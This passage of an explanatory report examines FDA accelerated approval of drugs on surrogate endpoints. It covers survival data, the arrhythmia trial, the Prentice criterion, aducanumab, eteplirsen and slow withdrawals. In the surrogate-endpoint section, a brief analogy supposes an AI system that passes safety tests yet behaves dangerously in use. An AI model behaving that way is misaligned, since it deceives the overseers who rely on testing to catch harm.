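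The two totals cover different numbers of people. The industry-sponsored figure works out at about three and a half months per patient and the critics' at about five, so the two groups disagree less about the average gain than their totals suggest. Naci and colleagues' more serious concern is that the gains were uneven. Three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the years gained. Of the 90 uses, 41 produced no gain and four appear to have shortened lives. About 80% of patients took a drug for a use that the FDA later converted, but only 45% took one for a use that proved to extend survival.

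Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. These estimates could be too high or too low. Naci and colleagues credited a drug with extra survival even when the difference could have been due to chance, and they did not count harm from side effects or improvements in quality of life.

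Breast cancer drugs that extended survival spent an average of 16 months under provisional approval, while those that did not spent 36. Because unsuccessful drugs stay provisional for longer, more patients take them on early evidence than take successful ones. The share of drugs that eventually succeed can therefore make the scheme look better than it was for the patients who used it.

### Is survival a fair test?

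Defenders of the pathway argue that survival is often a poor measure of what a drug does, because patients in a trial may switch treatments. In the lung cancer example, suppose patients live an average of 12 months on the existing treatment and 16 on the new drug. If half the patients in the comparison group take the new drug once their cancer grows, and each gains three months, that group's average rises to 13.5 months. The apparent benefit falls from four months to two and a half, and a trial of ordinary size may fail to detect it.

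Patterson and colleagues (2024), in *The Accelerated Approval Program for Oncology Drugs*, add two objections to Liu and colleagues' test. First, confirmatory trials often enrol patients with less severe disease, among whom a difference in survival is harder to show. Second, many of the drugs had only failed to beat the existing treatment by a statistically significant amount, but newspaper readers could conclude that most of them "don't work". Patterson and colleagues work for the National Pharmaceutical Council, which drug companies fund, but the second objection is sound. A drug that equals the standard treatment still helps patients, though it has not delivered the advantage over existing treatment that was a condition of its early approval.

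Cliff accepts part of the argument about switching. He would put most weight on survival in highly lethal cancers, such as glioblastoma, a brain tumour. In slower cancers, where later treatments can affect survival, he would also want good quality-of-life data. Liu and colleagues' figure of 43% already counted better quality of life as a benefit. Companies often do not collect the evidence that would support their case. Tibau and colleagues found quality-of-life results for only 35 of 102 confirmatory trials, and 14 of those showed an improvement.

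Naci and colleagues reply that companies should design confirmatory trials to measure survival wherever feasible and to avoid switching. This is difficult because patients whose cancer is growing may reasonably refuse to join a trial that denies them a drug already on sale. Switching can explain why a trial failed to show a real benefit, but researchers still need other evidence that the benefit exists.

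Records of ordinary treatment might supply the missing evidence. *Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports better outcomes with most of the accelerated-approval drugs studied than with existing treatments. Most of the researchers work for the drug company Genentech. A more basic weakness is that doctors choose who gets a new drug, so the patients who receive it may differ from those who do not. Such records can help when a disease is too rare for a large trial, but they are a weak substitute for a trial that a company could have run.

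The 43% figure could therefore be too low or too high. Longer or larger trials might reveal benefits that the existing ones missed, and some of the benefits that counted may be too small for patients to notice.

### Rival drug makers under one regulator

Drug companies also race one another. In April 2026 the FDA granted priority review to ifinatamab deruxtecan, a drug from Merck and its partner Daiichi Sankyo for an aggressive form of lung cancer. The drug carries chemotherapy to cells that have a protein called B7-H3 on their surface. According to Merck's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan Granted Priority Review in the U.S* (2026), it would be the first drug of its class for these patients. Several rivals were developing similar drugs.

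The companies withdrew the application in September, after the FDA indicated that their data did not meet the requirements for accelerated approval. OncLive's *Ifinatamab Deruxtecan BLA Voluntarily Withdrawn in Previously Treated Extensive-Stage SCLC* (2026) reports that tumours shrank substantially in 48% of the 137 patients who took the proposed dose. Responses lasted a median of 5.3 months, and an estimated 59% of patients were alive after nine months. Adverse events associated with death occurred in about 12%. The trial compared two doses of the drug with each other, not with an existing treatment, so it is hard to tell how many of those deaths the drug caused or how long the patients would have lived without it.

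Fidler (2026) writes in *Merck, Daiichi end plans to seek speedy approval of lung cancer ADC* that the decision "erases an edge" the companies had over their competitors. Merck and Daiichi Sankyo lost time, but their competitors need permission from the same agency, so none can take their place in the US market by offering the FDA weaker evidence. Careful AI developers fear that kind of rival. The FDA can keep a drug company like that out only within the United States, and Naci and colleagues note that some cancer drugs are still sold abroad for uses withdrawn in the US.

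Accelerated approval can also become harder to get as the race goes on. If a rival's B7-H3 drug wins regular approval first, a later applicant for accelerated approval must show an advantage over that drug as well as the other existing treatments.

A single regulator protects patients only as well as its standard does, and the conversions based on response rates show that the FDA's standard can weaken. Recent decisions suggest that the agency now gives more weight to survival. Merck and Daiichi Sankyo withdrew another lung cancer application in May 2025 after a confirmatory trial missed its survival goal (Fierce Biotech, *Daiichi, Merck pull HER3-DXd filing at FDA*). In November 2026 the FDA rejected Summit's drug ivonescimab, which had at first failed to extend survival in a form of lung cancer (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*). Three cases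 in 18 months are too few to show a lasting change.

Caution can also harm patients. If ifinatamab deruxtecan does prolong life, some patients will die sooner because the FDA wanted more evidence. The companies are now enrolling 540 patients in a trial that compares the drug with existing chemotherapy and mainly measures survival. They expect the main results in January 2028. Until then, doctors won't know whether a drug that shrinks tumours in almost half of patients also helps them live longer.

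## Why can a drug improve a measurement and fail the patient?

A drug can shrink a tumour without prolonging the patient's life, much as an AI system can pass a safety test and still behave dangerously in use. Doctors began to take this problem more seriously after a 1989 trial showed that drugs that steadied the heartbeat were killing patients.

### The arrhythmia trial

After a heart attack, the damaged heart often produces extra beats, in which a pumping chamber contracts before it has filled. Doctors wanted to stop these beats because, as *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* explains, they pump too little blood and can degenerate into fibrillation, an uncoordinated quivering that stops the circulation. Patients with many extra beats were also more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the beats well, so doctors expected them to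 save lives. The biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets later wrote that more than 200,000 Americans a year came to take drugs of this kind.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that expectation. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the patients had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier and had at least six extra beats an hour. Researchers checked that one of the drugs suppressed a patient's extra beats before assigning the patient at random to that drug or a placebo, so the surrogate had already improved in everyone who entered the comparison.

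The researchers stopped giving the two drugs after an average of ten months. The final report, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991), gives the causes of death, and Journal Watch (1991) gives the totals for each group.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
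| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs caused roughly one extra death for every 21 patients who took them. A doctor with 20 such patients could easily have blamed that death on the original heart attack. Nonfatal problems gave no warning either, because fainting, heart failure and new heart attacks were about equally common with and without the drugs. Only a randomised trial that counted deaths was likely to reveal the harm.

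The researchers continued with a third drug, moricizine, and tried to recruit patients more likely to have serious arrhythmias. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who did not take it, and the researchers stopped that trial too.

*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied these results too broadly, to people with quite different heart conditions. The trial showed that the drugs are dangerous after a heart attack, but it did not test them in anyone else.

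### How a marker and an outcome come apart

In *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials: Are We Being Misled?* (1996), Fleming and DeMets drew diagrams of the ways a surrogate can fail, which lecture slides at the University of Washington reproduce. In words, the main ones look like this:

| Problem | Diagram |
|---|---|
| The marker is not on the path to harm | Disease → harm. Disease → marker. Drug → marker only. |
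| The marker is on only one of several paths | Disease → marker → harm. Disease → other processes → harm. Drug → marker only. |
| The drug also acts outside the marker's path | Disease → marker → harm. Drug → marker. Drug → side effect → harm. |

Homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood, may be largely a marker of heart disease rather than a cause. People with high levels have more heart disease. In the HOPE-2 trial (2006), 5,522 people at high risk took B vitamins or a placebo for an average of five years. The vitamins lowered homocysteine, but 18.8% of the people taking them had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with 19.8% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

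Tumour size often reflects only one of several ways a cancer harms a patient. A drug may shrink the tumour visible on a scan while resistant cells keep growing elsewhere in the body. The patient may benefit, but less than doctors would expect from the scan.

Torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug from Pfizer, shows how a drug can do harm through an effect that the marker doesn't measure. It raised "good" cholesterol by 72% and lowered "bad" cholesterol by 25%. In a trial of 15,067 people, 93 died on torcetrapib and 59 in the comparison group. The drug also raised blood pressure, which cholesterol readings don't measure. The arrhythmia drugs probably did harm in a similar way, since they slow the electrical signals in the heart, and this can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged muscle. But the researchers wrote in 1991 that they did not know why the patients had died.

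A regulator who relies on a marker can also reject a useful drug. Fleming and DeMets describe a trial of interferon gamma for chronic granulomatous disease, an inherited disorder in which white blood cells cannot kill certain germs. Doctors had expected the drug to work by increasing the cells' output of superoxide, a chemical that helps kill bacteria. The drug had no detectable effect on this marker, but 14 of 63 treated patients had a serious infection, compared with 30 of 65 on placebo.

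### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice defined what a marker must do to rule out such failures. *Informed decision‐making* gives the definition: a test of whether a treatment affects the marker must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Let *Z* be the treatment a patient receives, *S* the surrogate and *T* the true outcome. The two central conditions are:

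- *P*(*T* | *S*) ≠ *P*(*T*). The marker carries some information about the outcome.
- *P*(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *S*). Once we know the marker, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the outcome.

The second condition, usually called Prentice's criterion, means that the treatment's whole effect must pass through the marker. This is much stronger than a correlation, as the lung cancer example shows. Tumours shrink in 20% of patients on the existing treatment and 45% on the new drug. Suppose that on the existing treatment, 60% of patients whose tumours shrink are alive after two years, compared with 30% of the others, so 36% of all patients on that treatment are alive. If the criterion holds, 43.5% of patients on the new drug will be alive after two years.

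But perhaps the tumours that shrank on the existing treatment were slow-growing ones, and those patients would have lived longer anyway. The new drug might then shrink tumours in another 25% of patients without prolonging anyone's life, leaving 36% alive on either treatment. Among patients on the new drug, 43% of those whose tumours shrank are still alive, compared with 30% of the others, so a doctor who looked only at these patients might wrongly conclude that the drug works. But tumour shrinkage fails Prentice's criterion. Among patients whose tumours shrank, 60% are alive on the existing treatment and only 43% on the new one, so survival still depends on the treatment after we take the marker into account.

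The criterion is clear in theory but hard to use. Researchers must show that a treatment has no effect beyond the marker, and failing to detect one may only mean that the trial was too small. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* gives this lack of statistical power as one reason researchers began pooling trials. Almost every drug also has some side effect, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls a marker that captures a treatment's full effect "probably unrealistic".

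### Evidence across many trials

To test whether drugs that improve the marker more also improve survival more, researchers collect randomised trials that measured both. For each trial, they calculate the drug's effect on the marker and its effect on survival, then plot the two effects as a point. If the points lie close to a rising line, a drug's effect on the marker in a new trial predicts its effect on survival fairly well. If the points are scattered, it doesn't, even when the marker accurately predicts which patients will live longest.

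Buyse and colleagues (2000) did this for advanced bowel cancer, using data on 3,791 patients in 25 trials. Tumours shrank in 22% of patients on the experimental treatments and 12% on the standard one, and patients whose tumours shrank lived longer. But a treatment that halved the odds of a tumour failing to shrink could be expected to lower the odds of death by only 6%. Differences in tumour response explained less than half of the variation in survival benefit between trials.

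*The Strength of Association Between Surrogate End Points and Survival in Oncology* (Prasad et al., 2015) reviewed 36 articles that had used this method, covering 65 combinations of a marker and a cancer type. It graded each combination by its correlation coefficient *r*, which is 1 when the effect on the marker perfectly predicts the effect on survival.

| Strength of the relation | Combinations |
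|---|---|
| Low (*r* of 0.7 or less) | 34 (52%) |
| Medium (between 0.7 and 0.85) | 16 (25%) |
| High (0.85 or more) | 15 (23%) |

At *r* = 0.7, the marker accounts for about half of the variation in survival benefit between trials. More than half of the combinations had a correlation no stronger than that, which helps to explain why so many cancer drugs with accelerated approval had not shown longer survival in their follow-up trials. Still, 15 of the correlations were strong, so it would be wrong to dismiss surrogates in general.

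Even with pooling, a new class of drug always requires some extrapolation, because a marker that works for chemotherapy may fail for a drug that attacks the cancer in another way. Pooling also requires enough trials that measured the true outcome. DeMets, Psaty and Fleming point out in *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* that the cost of such trials is a strong incentive to run smaller and shorter ones. If every company used the surrogate from the start, nobody could find out whether it was reliable.

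### Aducanumab and amyloid

Amyloid is a protein that builds up in clumps in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Aducanumab, an antibody made by Biogen, clears it. Biogen ran two trials of the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. Later data changed the result of EMERGE, where patients on the high dose declined 22% less than patients on placebo. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 2% more than patients on placebo. Yet the drug cleared most of the amyloid in both trials, 71% in EMERGE and 59% in ENGAGE.

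Biogen attributed the difference to dosing. It had changed the rules during the trials so that more patients could receive the full dose, and the change had affected fewer patients in ENGAGE. This explanation was plausible, but Biogen arrived at it after seeing the results. In November 2020 an FDA advisory committee considered whether EMERGE could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

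In June 2021 the FDA gave aducanumab accelerated approval because it considered clearing amyloid reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked its advisory committee about this rationale, and three members of the committee resigned. The FDA's defenders could reply that the drug clearly affected amyloid, that patients with a fatal disease had few options, and that accelerated approval exists for cases where the benefit is uncertain. Critics answered that regulators usually rely on a surrogate because nobody has measured the outcome yet. Biogen had already measured it in two large trials, and the results conflicted.

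Results from earlier amyloid drugs supported the critics. Ackley and colleagues (2021) pooled 14 trials and estimated that lowering amyloid by 0.1 units on a scan improved scores on a 30-point mental test by 0.03 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer antibodies have done somewhat better. The table shows how much less patients on these antibodies declined than patients on placebo, on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning.

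| Drug and trial | Patients in trial | Benefit in points | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aducanumab, EMERGE (high dose) | 1,638 | 0.39 | Yes |
| Aducanumab, ENGAGE (high dose) | 1,647 | −0.03 | No |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE I | 985 | 0.31 | No |
| Gantenerumab, GRADUATE II | 980 | 0.19 | No |
| Lecanemab, Clarity AD | 1,795 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Donanemab, TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2 | 1,736 | 0.70 | Yes |

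Lecanemab and donanemab both later received regular approval. These results make the FDA's 2021 judgement look more reasonable than it did at the time, since clearing amyloid does seem to slow the disease in some patients. But the amount of amyloid a drug clears poorly predicts how much it will help. By the end of its trials, gantenerumab had removed about as much amyloid as lecanemab, though more slowly, and its benefit was smaller and uncertain.

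Doctors also disagree about whether half a point matters. Andrews and colleagues (2019) estimated that the smallest change doctors consider meaningful in a patient with mild impairment is about one point. Supporters of the drugs reply that this threshold applies to changes in one person, not to average differences between groups, and that the benefit of slower decline may grow over the years. Patients have to weigh any benefit against the risk of swelling or bleeding in the brain, which is occasionally fatal. The question will stay open for aducanumab, because Biogen gave up the drug in 2024 and ended its confirmatory trial.

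### Eteplirsen and dystrophin

In Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a genetic disease that mainly affects boys, muscle cells make almost none of the protein dystrophin. Most patients can no longer walk by about age 12. People with a milder disease, Becker muscular dystrophy, make a shortened form of the protein that partly works. Eteplirsen, from Sarepta Therapeutics, makes cells skip a section of the faulty gene so they can produce a similar short form. It suits about 13% of Duchenne patients.

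Dystrophin is on the path to harm, because its absence causes the disease. The dispute was over how much of it a patient needs. Sarepta's main study had only 12 boys, four of whom received a placebo for the first 24 weeks. By the company's count, the share of muscle fibres containing dystrophin rose from 1.1% to 17.4% after 180 weeks. But that method counts a fibre with a trace of dystrophin the same as one with a normal amount. When researchers measured the quantity of the protein, it was 0.93% of the normal level. *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016) reports that the FDA then asked for measurements from a second study, with its own staff in the laboratory. In that study, dystrophin rose by about 0.3% of the normal level.

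Brennan's *FDA Panel Votes Against Approval for Sarepta DMD Drug* (2016) reports that the advisory committee voted 7–6 against accelerated approval. The FDA's staff were also split over whether such a small increase was reasonably likely to help. Ellis Unger, who led the office reviewing the drug, did not think it was, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, did. Pink Sheet's *Exondys Approval* reports that she rejected the idea that patients needed at least 10% of the normal amount. A group of Duchenne specialists supported approval in a letter published by UCLA (2016), citing their experience of research and care.

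Unger appealed. Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist, found that he had received a fair hearing but noted that a statistically significant increase of such "exceptionally small magnitude" does not imply a benefit. She urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the science or convene experts to do so. Califf deferred to Woodcock, and the FDA approved eteplirsen in September 2016.

Both sides had a reasonable case. The disease had no approved drug, boys were losing abilities they would not regain, and nobody had established a minimum useful amount of dystrophin. But the lack of a known minimum was also a reason for doubt. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* notes that the FDA had rejected an earlier Duchenne drug because three randomised trials, with 290 patients in total, showed no clear clinical benefit. According to *Dystrophin Cardiomyopathies*, the European regulator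 did not accept dystrophin as a surrogate.

The FDA later approved three similar drugs on the same marker. *Microdystrophin Expression as a Surrogate Endpoint for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy Clinical Trials* gives the increases in dystrophin as 0.92% of normal for golodirsen, 0.8% for casimersen and 5.3% for viltolarsen. All three have now missed the main goal of a placebo-controlled trial. Viltolarsen produced far more dystrophin than the other two, but *Report of the multistakeholder drug development round table meeting* records that a year of treatment did not significantly shorten the time boys took to rise from the floor.

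Sarepta tested golodirsen and casimersen in one trial, ESSENCE, with 228 boys. In November 2025 it announced that after 96 weeks the treated boys did not climb four steps significantly faster than those on placebo. NeurologyLive's *FDA Accepts Sarepta's sNDAs for Casimersen and Golodirsen for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* (2026) gives the difference as 0.06 steps per second (*p* = 0.309) and reports that the results on the main secondary measures were not significant either. Sarepta told analysts that the pandemic had distorted the trial because boys missed doses and were stuck at home (BioPharma Dive, 2025). When it left out the patients most affected, the difference rose to 0.11 steps per second but was still not significant, according to Muscular Dystrophy News' *DMD drugs show promise despite trial's missing main goal*. BriefGlance's *Sarepta Seeks Traditional FDA Approval for DMD Therapies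 Amid Conflicting Trial Data* reports a difference of 0.12 (*p* = 0.050) in an updated analysis that excluded data from 23 participants.

An exploratory analysis that only just reaches significance after exclusions is weak evidence of a benefit, though the pandemic may well have hidden a small one. The FDA is due to decide by 28 February 2027 whether to convert both approvals.

Eteplirsen has never had such a test. The FDA required only a trial of whether higher doses work better. *FDA-approved antisense oligonucleotide therapies for duchenne muscular dystrophy* (Moriyama, Moriyama and Yokota, 2026) lists its completion date as October 2026. All 160 boys in the trial receive the drug, so if the higher doses do no better than the standard one, eteplirsen could be working equally well at every dose or not at all.

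The best evidence in its favour comes from comparisons with untreated patients from outside the trials. In one, treated patients lived a median of 5.4 years longer, but care for the disease has also improved. Moriyama and colleagues cite an estimate that breathing support alone raised median survival from 19 years to almost 30, so a small difference in care between the groups could account for much of the gain.

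Dystrophin is still used as a surrogate. Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *FDA Accepts Dyne Therapeutics' Biologics License Application for Z-Rostudirsen* (2026) reports that the FDA is reviewing another drug of this type for accelerated approval, with a decision due in January 2027.

### Why viral load held up

The best-known surrogate that worked is one for HIV, but researchers used a different one first. When the FDA first approved HIV drugs on early evidence, it did so because they raised the number of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In the Concorde trial (1994), 1,749 people with HIV but no symptoms took zidovudine either immediately or only once their disease had progressed. Those who started immediately had higher CD4 counts, but 92% of them were alive after three years, compared with 94% of those who waited.

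Viral load, the amount of HIV's genetic material in the blood, proved more reliable. Nearly every route from infection to AIDS depends on the virus continuing to multiply, so a drug that stops it from multiplying blocks nearly all of them. Amyloid may not have such a central role in Alzheimer's disease, where other processes also damage the brain.

The effect was also large. Combinations of HIV drugs reduced the virus from tens of thousands of copies per millilitre of blood to a level that tests could barely detect, so there was no need to debate whether a change of less than 1% was enough. Drugs that attacked the virus in different ways gave similar results, so the link between viral load and illness probably did not depend on a peculiarity of one drug. Murray and colleagues (1999), at the FDA, found that patients whose viral load fell further and stayed down longer were less likely to get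 sicker.

The FDA came to grant accelerated approval to HIV drugs that suppressed the virus for 24 weeks, and regular approval to those that suppressed it for 48. Requiring longer suppression was a sensible use of a surrogate, because the virus can become resistant to a drug that works well at first.

Even viral load does not fully meet Prentice's criterion. The HIV Surrogate Marker Collaborative Group (2000) pooled trials of older drugs and found that two treatments could have similar effects on the markers but different effects on illness and death. Viral load also does not measure a drug's other effects on the body. Abacavir suppresses the virus well, but about one patient in 20 had an allergic reaction to it that could be fatal. Doctors now use a genetic test to identify patients at risk before prescribing it.

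## What happened when follow-up studies were late or failed?

A surrogate endpoint that works for one drug can fail for the next, so accelerated approval depends on a confirmatory trial after the drug is on the market. Companies have often taken years to finish that trial, and removing a drug that failed has often taken years more. A developer that released an AI system provisionally would also need a workable way to withdraw it.

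### Five removals compared

FDA's *Withdrawn* list gives the dates of approval and removal for most of the cancer drugs in this table.

| Drug and use | Approved | Negative result | Removed | Time from result to removal | Who resisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avastin, breast cancer | February 2008 | By July 2010 | November 2011 | At least 16 months | The maker, many patients, some doctors |
| Makena, preterm birth | February 2011 | March 2019 | April 2023 | 4 years | The maker |
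| Pepaxto, multiple myeloma | February 2021 | July 2021 | February 2024 | 2 years 7 months | The maker |
| Zepzelca, relapsed lung cancer | June 2020 | December 2020 and June 2026 | 30 September 2026 | 5 years 9 months from the first, under 4 months from the second | The maker, after the first result |
| Blenrep, multiple myeloma | August 2020 | November 2022 | February 2023 | 3 months | Nobody |

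Genentech's drug Avastin (bevacizumab) slows the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. It was already on sale for other cancers when the FDA approved it for advanced breast cancer, against a 5–4 vote of its advisers. In the one trial behind that approval, it delayed the growth of the cancer by a median of 5.5 months but did not significantly lengthen survival. *Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* (Vitry, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) reports that in two further trials the delay was only 0.9 to 2.9 months, again with no clear gain in survival. Across the three trials, 37% of women on Avastin had a severe, life-threatening or fatal side effect, compared with 23% on chemotherapy alone. In July 2010 the advisers voted 12–1 to remove the breast cancer use, but Genentech asked for a hearing, and the FDA did not remove it until November 2011.

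Makena took much longer to withdraw. It was the only drug approved to prevent another premature birth in women who had already had one. After the confirmatory trial failed, the FDA proposed in 2020 to withdraw it. The maker, Covis, refused, and Michigan Public (2023) reports that two years passed before the hearing. Covis argued that the trial had enrolled a different population and that Makena might still help women at high risk. According to BioSpace's *FDA Keeps Jazz’s SCLC Treatment on the Market Despite Failed Confirmatory Trial*, the FDA's advisers answered that they would not have recommended approval in 2011 if they had seen both trials. They voted 14–1 for removal. Covis offered to withdraw the drug in March 2023, as Drug Topics' *FDA Officially Withdraws Approval of Makena After Lengthy Debate* (2023) notes. It wanted to wind down sales gradually, but the FDA ordered an immediate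 end in April. The notice from the FDA (2023) also withdrew eight generic versions, which relied on the same unconfirmed benefit.

In July 2021, within five months of approving Pepaxto, the FDA warned that patients who took it in the confirmatory trial had a higher risk of death. Its maker, Oncopeptides, stopped US sales that October and asked the FDA to withdraw the approval, but took back the request in January 2022 after a new analysis of the survival data. European regulators approved the drug later that year for a narrower group of patients, so the company's interpretation of the trial was at least arguable. Most of the delay came from a dispute over a US approval that the company was no longer using.

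### Zepzelca and the failed trial that did not count

Zepzelca (lurbinectedin), from Jazz Pharmaceuticals, received accelerated approval for small cell lung cancer that had grown after chemotherapy. Half a year later, its first large trial failed. Jazz objected that the trial had combined Zepzelca with another chemotherapy drug and used a lower dose than the approved one (2 milligrams per square metre of body surface instead of 3.2). A law firm petitioned the FDA in March 2021 to withdraw the approval, according to FDAnews' *FDA Turns Down Withdrawal Petition for Lung Cancer Drug Approval*. The FDA rejected the petition in 2022. It accepted that the dose might explain the failure and noted that these patients had few other options.

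That was a reasonable position, but it made everything depend on a new trial at the right dose, which began only in late 2021. *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026) gives the results, which Jazz announced in June 2026. Patients on Zepzelca alone lived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 months for patients on older chemotherapy. Fewer patients on Zepzelca had serious side effects from treatment (35%, compared with 64%), but the trial's main goal was longer survival, and the results showed no sign of that. Jazz agreed to give up the approval, and the FDA withdrew it on 30 September. Patients can still get Zepzelca as part of an earlier stage of treatment, for which a separate trial supported a regular approval.

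### Why removal is slow

The company usually goes on selling the drug while the argument continues. Fierce Pharma's *Jazz to withdraw Zepzelca with FDA in second-line small cell lung cancer* reports that Zepzelca's sales were $106 million in the second quarter of 2026, and that 60% to 70% of US sales came from uses other than the newer, earlier-stage one. If that split holds for all its sales, a three-month delay was worth about $65–75 million in revenue. Financial analysts thought that losing the breast cancer approval could cost Genentech nearly $1 billion. With that much money at stake, even an honest company can find the case for one more analysis persuasive.

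Patients and doctors also come to rely on a drug. About 17,000 women were taking Avastin for advanced breast cancer when the FDA moved to withdraw it. The agency received around 450 public submissions, mostly from people who believed the drug had helped them or someone close to them. Some survivors who spoke at the hearing called themselves "super-responders". They may have been right about their own cases, but researchers had found no way to predict who would respond. Such hearings also attract people whose treatment went well. One cancer survivor told the panel about a woman who had bled severely and another who had a brain haemorrhage, and said "those people don't come to testify".

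Institutions can also keep a drug in use. After the hearing, Medicare announced that it would keep paying for Avastin when doctors prescribed it for breast cancer. An influential guideline committee voted 24–0, with one abstention, to keep recommending it. Vitry and colleagues note that nine of the 27 members of the panel responsible for those guidelines had received financial support from Genentech, although nobody knows whether this affected the vote. Many doctors still cut back before the legal process ended. Among 570 oncologists, use of Avastin for breast cancer fell by 37% between May and November 2010, and by 63% by the time the FDA was about to make the withdrawal official. The bad news and the advisers' public vote probably caused much of this decline.

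Patients' reluctance to join a trial of a drug already on sale can delay the result that would show whether it works. Having the drug on the market can also delay research on rival treatments. Matthew Herder points out in *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* that doctors are less likely to refer patients to a trial when a therapy for the same disease is already available.

NPR's *Drugmakers are slow to prove medicines that got a fast track* (2023) found that 50 of the confirmatory studies then outstanding, or 42%, had started more than a year after the drug's approval or had not started at all. Four still had not started more than ten years after approval.

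The FDA contributed to these delays. Herder interviewed 23 senior officials and found that the deadlines for reviewing new drugs, which Congress ties to the fees companies pay, pulled staff away from designing follow-up studies. One official called a promising new therapy "the squeaky wheel that gets the grease". Companies preferred to settle the details of a study in private after approval, because the FDA posts its approval letters online.

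Hearings add more time. When the Avastin case went to a hearing, the Commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, could discuss it with the agency's own drug reviewers only on the record, on the same terms as with Genentech. The regulations for accelerated approval expressly excluded this separation because their drafters wanted withdrawal to be fast. Hamburg adopted it anyway to keep the decision independent and open. This made the decision fairer, but an official told Herder that the experience had been "Armageddon", and that companies treat a provisional approval as "a vested right" even though they accepted the conditions at the start.

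### How many patients took the drugs meanwhile

Parikh, Hubbard and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to US Cancer Drugs With Lack of Confirmed Benefit*, measured the effect of these delays on patients. They chose five cancer uses of three immunotherapy drugs. Each use had received accelerated approval, then lost it after failing a confirmatory trial. They examined the records of 4,342 patients with one of the five cancers. Between approval and withdrawal, eligible patients started 1,361 treatments that used one of these drugs, or 26.1% of all the treatments they started.

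Doctors chose the provisional drug for 35.5% of new treatments before a negative trial was published, and for 15.7% between publication and the drug's withdrawal. Avoiding the earlier use would have meant making every patient wait for the trial, but faster withdrawal could have prevented much of the later use. In stomach cancer, the drug was withdrawn three years after the result was published, and it still accounted for 38.6% of new treatments during those years, though the number of patients was small.

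Many of these patients may still have benefited, since a drug can help without working better than the standard treatment. But some will have taken a drug with no proven advantage instead of an established treatment.

An estimated 30,374 (17%) of the Medicare patients that Naci and colleagues studied took a cancer drug for a use that the FDA or the company later withdrew. This percentage is lower than Parikh and colleagues' because it covers all cancer uses with accelerated approval, including the successful ones.

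### Has removal become faster?

Withdrawals seem to have become faster. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff found that the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6 among cancer drug uses approved between 2013 and 2017. AACR reports that Liu welcomed the change because it means ineffective drugs spend less time on the market.

The real improvement is probably smaller. The study followed drugs only until mid-2023, so it could count a use approved in 2017 only if that use was withdrawn within about six and a half years. The lymphoma drug Aliqopa, approved in September 2017, was withdrawn in March 2024, too late to be included. There are also very few early cases. The FDA's list contains just one withdrawn cancer use approved in 2013, a use of ibrutinib that lasted nine and a half years, and it may account for most of the starting figure.

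Studies over longer periods give figures in between. Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, found a median of 3.8 years from approval to withdrawal for 31 withdrawn cancer drug uses that had been approved between 1992 and 2022. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* gives a mean of 5.0 years (range 1.3 to 10.1) for 23 withdrawn uses that the FDA had approved on trials without a comparison group.

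Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to help. Among the uses that were eventually withdrawn, Tibau and colleagues found a median time to removal of 3.8 years if the trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it was not. The evidence is only suggestive, since there were just 31 cases and both groups varied widely. But the difference makes sense, because a delay in starting a trial normally delays its results by the same amount.

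The same study shows that some failures were fairly predictable. Uses whose early trials scored low on a European scale of patient benefit had more than four times the odds of withdrawal. Nine of the 31 withdrawals were due to a lack of confirmatory data rather than a bad result.

### The reform of 2022

Congress changed the rules for early approval in December 2022, while Makena's case was still undecided and soon after the dispute over aducanumab. The new law dealt with what happens around and after early approval but kept the standard for granting it.

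| Matter | Earlier practice | Since the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the confirmatory trial | The FDA expected trials usually to be under way at approval | The FDA may insist on this, or set a date soon after approval |
| Terms of the trial | Company and agency often settled details after approval | The FDA must set the conditions by the day of approval |
| Progress reports | Once a year | About every 180 days, with publication |
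| Failure to pursue the trial | Grounds for withdrawal | Also a violation of the law in itself |
| Withdrawal | A hearing before the agency | Notice and explanation, a meeting, a written appeal and public comment |

The word "may" in the first row means that the FDA can still approve a drug whose trial has not begun. In January 2025 the agency proposed that a trial should count as "under way" when it has a realistic completion date, the company has shown that it can meet that date, and patients have begun to enrol.

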